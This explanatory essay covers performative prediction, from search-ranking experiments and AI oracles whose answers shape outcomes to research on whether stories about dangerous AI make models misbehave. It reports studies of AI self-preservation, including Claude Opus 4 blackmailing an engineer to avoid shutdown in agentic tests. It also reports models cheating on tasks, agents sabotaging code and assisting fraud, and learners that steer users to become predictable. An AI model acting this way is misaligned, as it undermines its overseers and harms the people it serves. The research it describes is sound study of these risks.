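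*Performative Power* derived one such bound from an existing study of search advertising. Moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first raised its clicks per appearance by 0.0048, about 21% of the second slot's average. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) ran their own experiment on search results, under a title borrowed from MacKenzie's book. They could not alter Google's algorithm, so they wrote a browser extension that rearranged the results on users' screens. For each new search, the extension applied a randomly chosen arrangement before the page appeared, with a delay of about 40 milliseconds. It recorded the position of each click but not the search terms or the sites visited.

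Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 participants made 56,971 clicks, almost all of them on Google. Google's first result received 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when the extension swapped it with the second result. Swapping it with the third result more than halved its clicks. Advertisements and shopping boxes increased the effect. The result received 66% fewer clicks when the extension moved it down one place and left these items visible than when it kept the result first and hid them. That figure comes only from searches where Google displayed a shopping box, and those searches accounted for 3.2% of clicks.

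Under every arrangement, whichever result came first received the most clicks. If a search engine ranked pages by clicks alone, the clicks could therefore appear to confirm almost any of these orders, so each order was close to performatively stable. Relevance still mattered, because the result Google had ranked first received more clicks in the top position than the results it had ranked second or third did there.

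Because the arrangements were random, this is much stronger causal evidence than the history of option prices provides. It is less clear how far the numbers apply to other people, since the researchers recruited participants through personal contacts and email. However, the European Commission had reported a similar effect in the United Kingdom for a drop of two places.

The Commission's figure came from a 2017 antitrust case in which it fined Google's parent company, Alphabet, €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service over rivals in search results. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues showed how an investigator might use performative power in such a case. Suppose a rival gets 80% of its visitors from Google, and 70% of those arrive when it is one of the top two results. If demotion and added boxes would reduce its clicks by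 66% in first place and by a fifth less than that in second, a cautious average is about 53%. Google could then redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the rival's traffic.

The 80% is close to a figure in the Commission's decision, but the 70% and the smaller effect in second place are assumptions, so the result is best read as a demonstration of the method. Even a sound estimate would show only that Google was able to divert the traffic, and a court would still have to decide whether doing so was unlawful.

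### Accuracy as an incentive to steer

A platform with performative power can improve its predictions by learning more about its users or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict, as the optimal model did with the coin. A measure of accuracy does not distinguish between the two.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether training methods would exploit this. In one test, a learner had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero. Predicting zero for both was best in the current round, but predicting more than 0.5 for one of them stopped the other from varying in the next round, which made it easier to predict. Ordinary training almost never led to this behaviour. It often appeared when the researchers kept the same measure of accuracy but added population-based training, which runs many learners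 side by side and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. Learners that had made later rounds easier to predict scored better, so they were copied more often.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Seeing an article made simulated users more interested in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw became less likely to return. Population-based training raised accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests more and drove away some kinds of user sooner. In many runs, only one kind of user was left after a few hundred steps. The simulation shows that changing the training method can increase such effects even when the stated goal stays the same. It is not evidence that real recommenders change people this way, because the users' reactions were built into it. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own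 earlier influence, largely worked in the simple tests but failed in the recommender.

The same problem arises for an "oracle", an AI system that only answers questions. Some researchers hope such a system would be safer than one that acts in the world, but its answers can still affect what happens. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) gives the example of a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed. If her investors also read the answer, a forecast of 10% may discourage them enough to lower her chances to 10%, while a forecast of 90% may attract enough money to raise them to 90%. Both are correct public forecasts in the sense of 1954, so accuracy alone cannot determine which one the oracle should give, even though the choice affects whether the company succeeds.

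Choosing a better scoring method does not solve the problem. A strictly proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score only if they report their true beliefs, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proved that, for every such rule, there are situations in which the highest-scoring forecast is inaccurate, even though exactly one accurate forecast exists. In the coin example, a forecaster scored by squared error gets the best expected score by saying 75%, although the true chance will then be 72.5%.

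Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed scoring an AI oracle only on answers that nobody reads. On a small, random share of occasions, an automatic system hides the oracle's answer, waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it. Otherwise, people read the answer and the oracle gets no reward. The oracle therefore does best by predicting what would happen if nobody saw its answer, and it gains nothing by influencing readers. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reached the same conclusion by tracing which events can affect the oracle's reward.

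The drawback is that the answers people do read may be wrong. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If investors saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have made 6 without a forecast, the network learned to forecast 6, and the company then made 7.8. The correct public forecast would have been 10.5. The network's error fell to zero for forecasts that investors didn't see, but not for those they did.

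Heitzig objected that such an oracle describes the wrong world, because anyone who has read the answer knows that it was not hidden. This is a serious problem for the founder, who wants to know what will happen after her investors see the forecast, but it matters much less for warnings. Someone who asks whether a dam will fail wants to know what will happen if nobody acts, and hopes to prove the answer wrong. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) also observed that people who ask an oracle about future risks want self-defeating predictions. But the original scheme has to hide some real answers, and one of them might be the warning about the dam. The 2021 paper avoids this by having the oracle plan as if nobody will read its answer, without actually hiding it.

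Heitzig's own solution is to have the oracle report a range set by a mathematical rule, so that it cannot choose among self-fulfilling answers. In simple cases, the range runs from what would happen without any information to the self-fulfilling forecast reached by repeatedly updating the answer. For the fictional company, the range would be 6 to 10.5, provided that investors act on some value within it. The oracle would still influence investors and would need to estimate how they would react to many possible answers. Developers also could not simply train it by rewarding accurate ranges, because proper scoring rules do not work well for such forecasts.

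## Evidence on whether writing about dangerous AI makes it more likely

Large language models learn from text that includes research, journalism and fiction about AI systems that deceive people or resist shutdown. In 2025 the AI researcher Alex Turner wrote about "self-fulfilling misalignment", the hypothesis that such text makes models more likely to behave this way. (A model is misaligned if it acts against its developers' intentions.) Writing about dangerous AI could also work through people, by affecting who builds and funds AI and how much they hurry. Researchers can test for the first effect by training two models on different text and comparing them, but they can't test for the second in the same way because nobody can rerun the history of the AI industry without the warnings.

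### Training models on stories about AI

Most of a language model's training is pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word in a large body of general text. Midtraining continues this on a smaller, selected set of text, and post-training then teaches the model how to behave, for example as a helpful assistant. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied only the text about AI.

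The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they removed most text about AI, replacing about 9% of the pretraining data. They trained others on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, such as mock news articles and film plots, in which an AI system in a high-stakes situation did either the wrong thing or the right thing. These documents made up about 1% of the text when the researchers added them throughout training.

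The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. That question came from a passage in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about AI escaping human control. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, but not those in the other 1,503, which came from a textbook.

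| Text about AI in training | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, questions without | Questions with matching documents, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misalignment stories added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Misalignment stories added in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Misalignment stories added in a final extra stage | 74% | 68% | 43% |
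| Alignment stories added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |

A model that answered at random would make the misaligned choice half the time, so the ordinary model was only slightly better than chance. Adding misalignment stories throughout training raised the rate of misaligned choices by six points on questions with matching documents and had no effect on the others. Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, so a difference that small could be random variation between training runs. The rates for models that got the stories late in training are much harder to explain that way, because they are well above half even on questions without matching documents.

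All the models then went through the same post-training. Afterwards, the model with misalignment stories throughout had a rate of 21%, against 34% for the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggested that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to remove. But the models that got the stories late were still worse than the ordinary one, so whether the stories helped or harmed could depend on when they entered training.

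The fall from 45% to 31% in the model trained without AI text does not show how much the warnings contributed, because the filter also removed favourable and neutral writing about AI. Adding alignment stories worked far better than removing AI text. Many of these stories were also about dangerous AI, since they described an AI that considered a harmful action and rejected it.

### What later training does to the effect

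OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tests the same documents on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers midtrained one copy of the model on about 340 million tokens (words or parts of words) of alignment stories and another on the same number of tokens of misalignment stories, and gave a third copy neither. They then trained all three to reason through math and coding problems, but left out safety training so that it could not hide the effect of the stories.

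On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the three models ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. On more realistic chat tests, both models trained on stories did at least as well as the third. The model trained on misalignment stories scored higher than the one trained on alignment stories on a test of concern for human well-being, but did worse on a blackmail test. In tests where the models acted as agents, for example by writing code, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI speculated that any writing about alignment, whether it shows AI behaving well or badly, might make the subject more salient to a model. The results are evidence against a large, lasting effect from this quantity of stories, but the researchers added the stories only in midtraining and acknowledged that 340 million tokens might be too few.

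*We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* is the AI Futures Project's reply to critics who said that scenarios like its own *AI 2027* could cause the behaviour they describe. It points out that Anthropic's model Claude mostly behaves like the helpful assistant its developers trained, not like the robots of science fiction. Claude also seems to share its developer's concern for animals, which is absent from most internet text. The group expected post-training to take up a growing share of computing power and thought this would further weaken the influence of pretraining.

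It also discussed an earlier experiment in which Anthropic trained models on fake documents describing how Claude cheats on tasks. These models cheated more, but post-training aimed at their behaviour removed most of the effect. Later work suggests that very little post-training can change what a model does. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) midtrained a model on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for dispatching trading ships. They then gave it 8,192 examples in which the charter and the pursuit of profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. After the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time, though it still endorsed it when asked.

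The group's other argument was that one more scenario is "a drop in the ocean". *Alignment Pretraining* supports this. The researchers added about 5 billion tokens of stories in pretraining, equivalent to half a million essays of 10,000 tokens each, and the finished model was no worse. The argument is weaker for writing about a particular model, because that model or its successors might treat the text as a description of themselves. The group acknowledged this possibility in a footnote.

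### Claude and the blackmail tests

Post-training can outweigh pretraining only in situations it prepares a model for. In 2025 Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* described tests in which models from several companies worked as agents in fictional firms and had no ethical way to achieve their goals. In one test, a model learned that an engineer about to shut it down was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

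Nearly all of Claude's safety training at the time consisted of chat, without the tools that an agent uses. In the technical version of that post, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) argued that Claude therefore fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. As evidence, they reported that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

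Kutasov and colleagues then trained an experimental model on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on fictional stories about well-behaved AI. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on constitutional documents survived further post-training. This conflicts with the fading effects at OpenAI, but the two companies used different documents, models and later training. Tice and colleagues found that classic novels rewritten to include a loyal AI companion helped much less than documents about high-stakes decisions. Anthropic's stories explained the reasons for a character's choices, which may have helped, but Kutasov and colleagues were unsure which features mattered.

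Anthropic went further on the social network X, where it said it believed the original source of the blackmail was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", as Leistner (2026) reported in *Anthropic says 'evil AI' stories were responsible for Claude's blackmail attempts*. The experiments do not establish this, because training can suppress a behaviour whatever its cause. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on 3 million tokens of advice to people facing ethical dilemmas. This almost eliminated misbehaviour in blackmail and similar tests, but it does not show that a lack of such advice had caused the blackmail.

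*Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, made this objection. ("Hyperstition" is a name for fictions that make themselves real.) The post offered two other explanations that fit the same results. Claude might have imitated human blackmailers in fiction, in a scenario whose planted clues all pointed to blackmail, or post-training might have given it a weak drive for power. A commenter replied that the positive stories at least showed that pretraining still influenced Claude's behaviour. That is a fair reading, but it does not show that stories about evil AI in particular were responsible. A better test would remove those stories from one model's pretraining data and stories about human blackmailers from another's, and compare how often each model blackmailed. The models that Tice and colleagues trained come closest to such a comparison, but they are too small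 to act as agents in these scenarios.

### Hype, races and shared beliefs

Claims about how AI warnings affect people rest on history, interviews and public statements. In 2021, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a vendor's exaggerated promises and presents them as dangers. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, connects the term with an argument by the writer Cory Doctorow about Meta, Facebook's owner. Doctorow argues that investors will put money into Meta if they believe its technology is extraordinarily good at making people buy things, so a critic who warns that Meta can control minds helps Meta persuade them.

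Futurism's *Blame Game* (2026), an article about the blackmail tests, made a similar charge against AI companies, arguing that the more threatening the problem they describe, the more easily they can sell a solution. Writing about dangerous AI also draws attention away from existing harms. Vinsel (2024), in an essay summarised in the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, complained that critics prefer to study hyped new technologies over those already doing harm.

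These writers show that companies have a motive to exaggerate, but they don't show how much investment comes from critics' warnings rather than from the companies' own marketing or working products. The best reply is that a warning can benefit a company and still be true. Anyone who doubts that models blackmail people in tests can run the tests, and the result will not depend on who profits from it. Criti-hype is a more serious problem when a critic relies on a vendor's claims about future products, which nobody can test yet.

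*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), by the philosopher Stephen Cave and the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, describes another risk. If a government believes that a rival is racing for AI, it sees safety work as a delay it can't risk. It speeds up, and the rival takes this as proof that the race is real. Much as in Merton's bank run, the belief helps bring about what it predicts. Talk of such a race was already common. In 2017, for example, Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. A more recent possible example is *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, which urged the United States to stay ahead of China. The LessWrong discussion *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment* lists the essay alongside "race dynamics".

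The Cold War shows that the mechanism is possible. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. The United States built up its missile forces rapidly, although it turned out to have been ahead all along. But countries and companies also have military and commercial reasons to compete over AI, and might do so even if nobody called it a race. Showing that the talk mattered would require evidence that decision-makers changed their plans because of it, such as internal documents that cite a rival's supposed progress. Some warnings could also discourage a race, because two rivals that both fear losing control of AI have a reason to slow down together.

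Sociologists of expectations, including Harro van Lente, study how promises about a technology attract the money and staff needed to fulfil them. Once enough people share an expectation, it becomes a requirement, because a firm that ignores it risks falling behind. The usual example is Moore's law, the prediction that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at regular intervals. Chipmakers wrote it into joint plans, and suppliers then worked to meet the dates. In 2009, Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim extended this analysis to nations with the idea of sociotechnical imaginaries, shared visions of a desirable future that institutions adopt and act on. They found that American officials pictured nuclear power as a danger for the state to contain, while South Korean officials pictured it as a means of national development.

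Warnings about AI may attract people in the same way. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, best known for arguing that AI could kill everyone, had done more than anyone else to accelerate human-level AI. Altman said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped the AI company DeepMind get funding and influenced the decision to start OpenAI. Altman took part in that decision, so his account deserves some weight, but it is also a provocative remark about a critic.

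The main objection to the sociologists' account is that causation can run the other way, since investors and engineers also choose a technology because it already works. Successful prophecies are also easier to remember than failed ones, and shared expectations could not keep chips improving at the old pace once physical limits made this harder. The strongest evidence for the account therefore comes from cases where money or staff arrived before there were many results, as with DeepMind's early funding.

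In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced enthusiasm and alarm about AI to a common source. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argued that these movements grew out of twentieth-century eugenics and share a vision of a vast technological future. People who believe in that future may see advanced AI as the way to reach it or as the greatest threat to it. Either way, they are likely to think AI is the most important thing to work on, and some conclude that they should build it before others do.

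Their evidence consists of intellectual history and of overlapping members and funders. For example, Open Philanthropy, a funder with close ties to effective altruism, granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, partly out of concern about AI risk. Such links are easy to document, but it is harder to show that ideology, rather than profit or curiosity, explains what companies built. In 2023, Eli Sennesh and James Hughes objected that an earlier version of the argument treated movements with very different politics as one conspiracy. The same beliefs also lead some people to found AI companies and others to campaign for a ban, so the beliefs alone cannot explain either choice. The claim that worry about AI brought money to particular companies can survive this objection, but it is much harder to defend the claim that a single ideology drives the industry.

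### Warnings that aim to defeat themselves

People who warn about AI usually hope their warnings will not come true. If a disaster does not happen, people may have prevented it by acting on the warning, so its absence does not show that the warning was wrong.

Suppose we think a warning is equally likely to be right or wrong. If it is right, the chance of disaster is 80% when people ignore it and 10% when they act on it. If it is wrong, there will be no disaster either way. When people ignore the warning and nothing happens, the probability that it was right falls from 50% to about 17%. When they act on it and nothing happens, the probability falls only to about 47%. So when people act on a warning, the absence of a disaster is almost no evidence of whether it was right, and we need other evidence of what would have happened without the response.

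Some of that evidence exists for one warning, Anthropic's 2025 report on blackmail. Anthropic wrote that current safety training did not reliably prevent such behaviour, though it knew of no case outside tests. It then changed its training, and every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 until the results were published in May 2026 scored zero on the blackmail test. Kutasov and colleagues compared models with and without the new kinds of training, so we can be fairly confident that the training reduced blackmail in tests. Nobody has made a similar comparison in real offices, so if Claude never blackmails an actual engineer, that could be because the training worked or because AI systems rarely get such a clear opportunity outside tests.

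A published warning can also make the test behind it less reliable. Later models may learn about the blackmail scenario in pretraining, so Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models pretrained before the report came out. Developers can also train models on similar scenarios. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described other failures by leading models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. The published warning may have helped to reduce blackmail in tests, but AI agents still misbehave in other ways.
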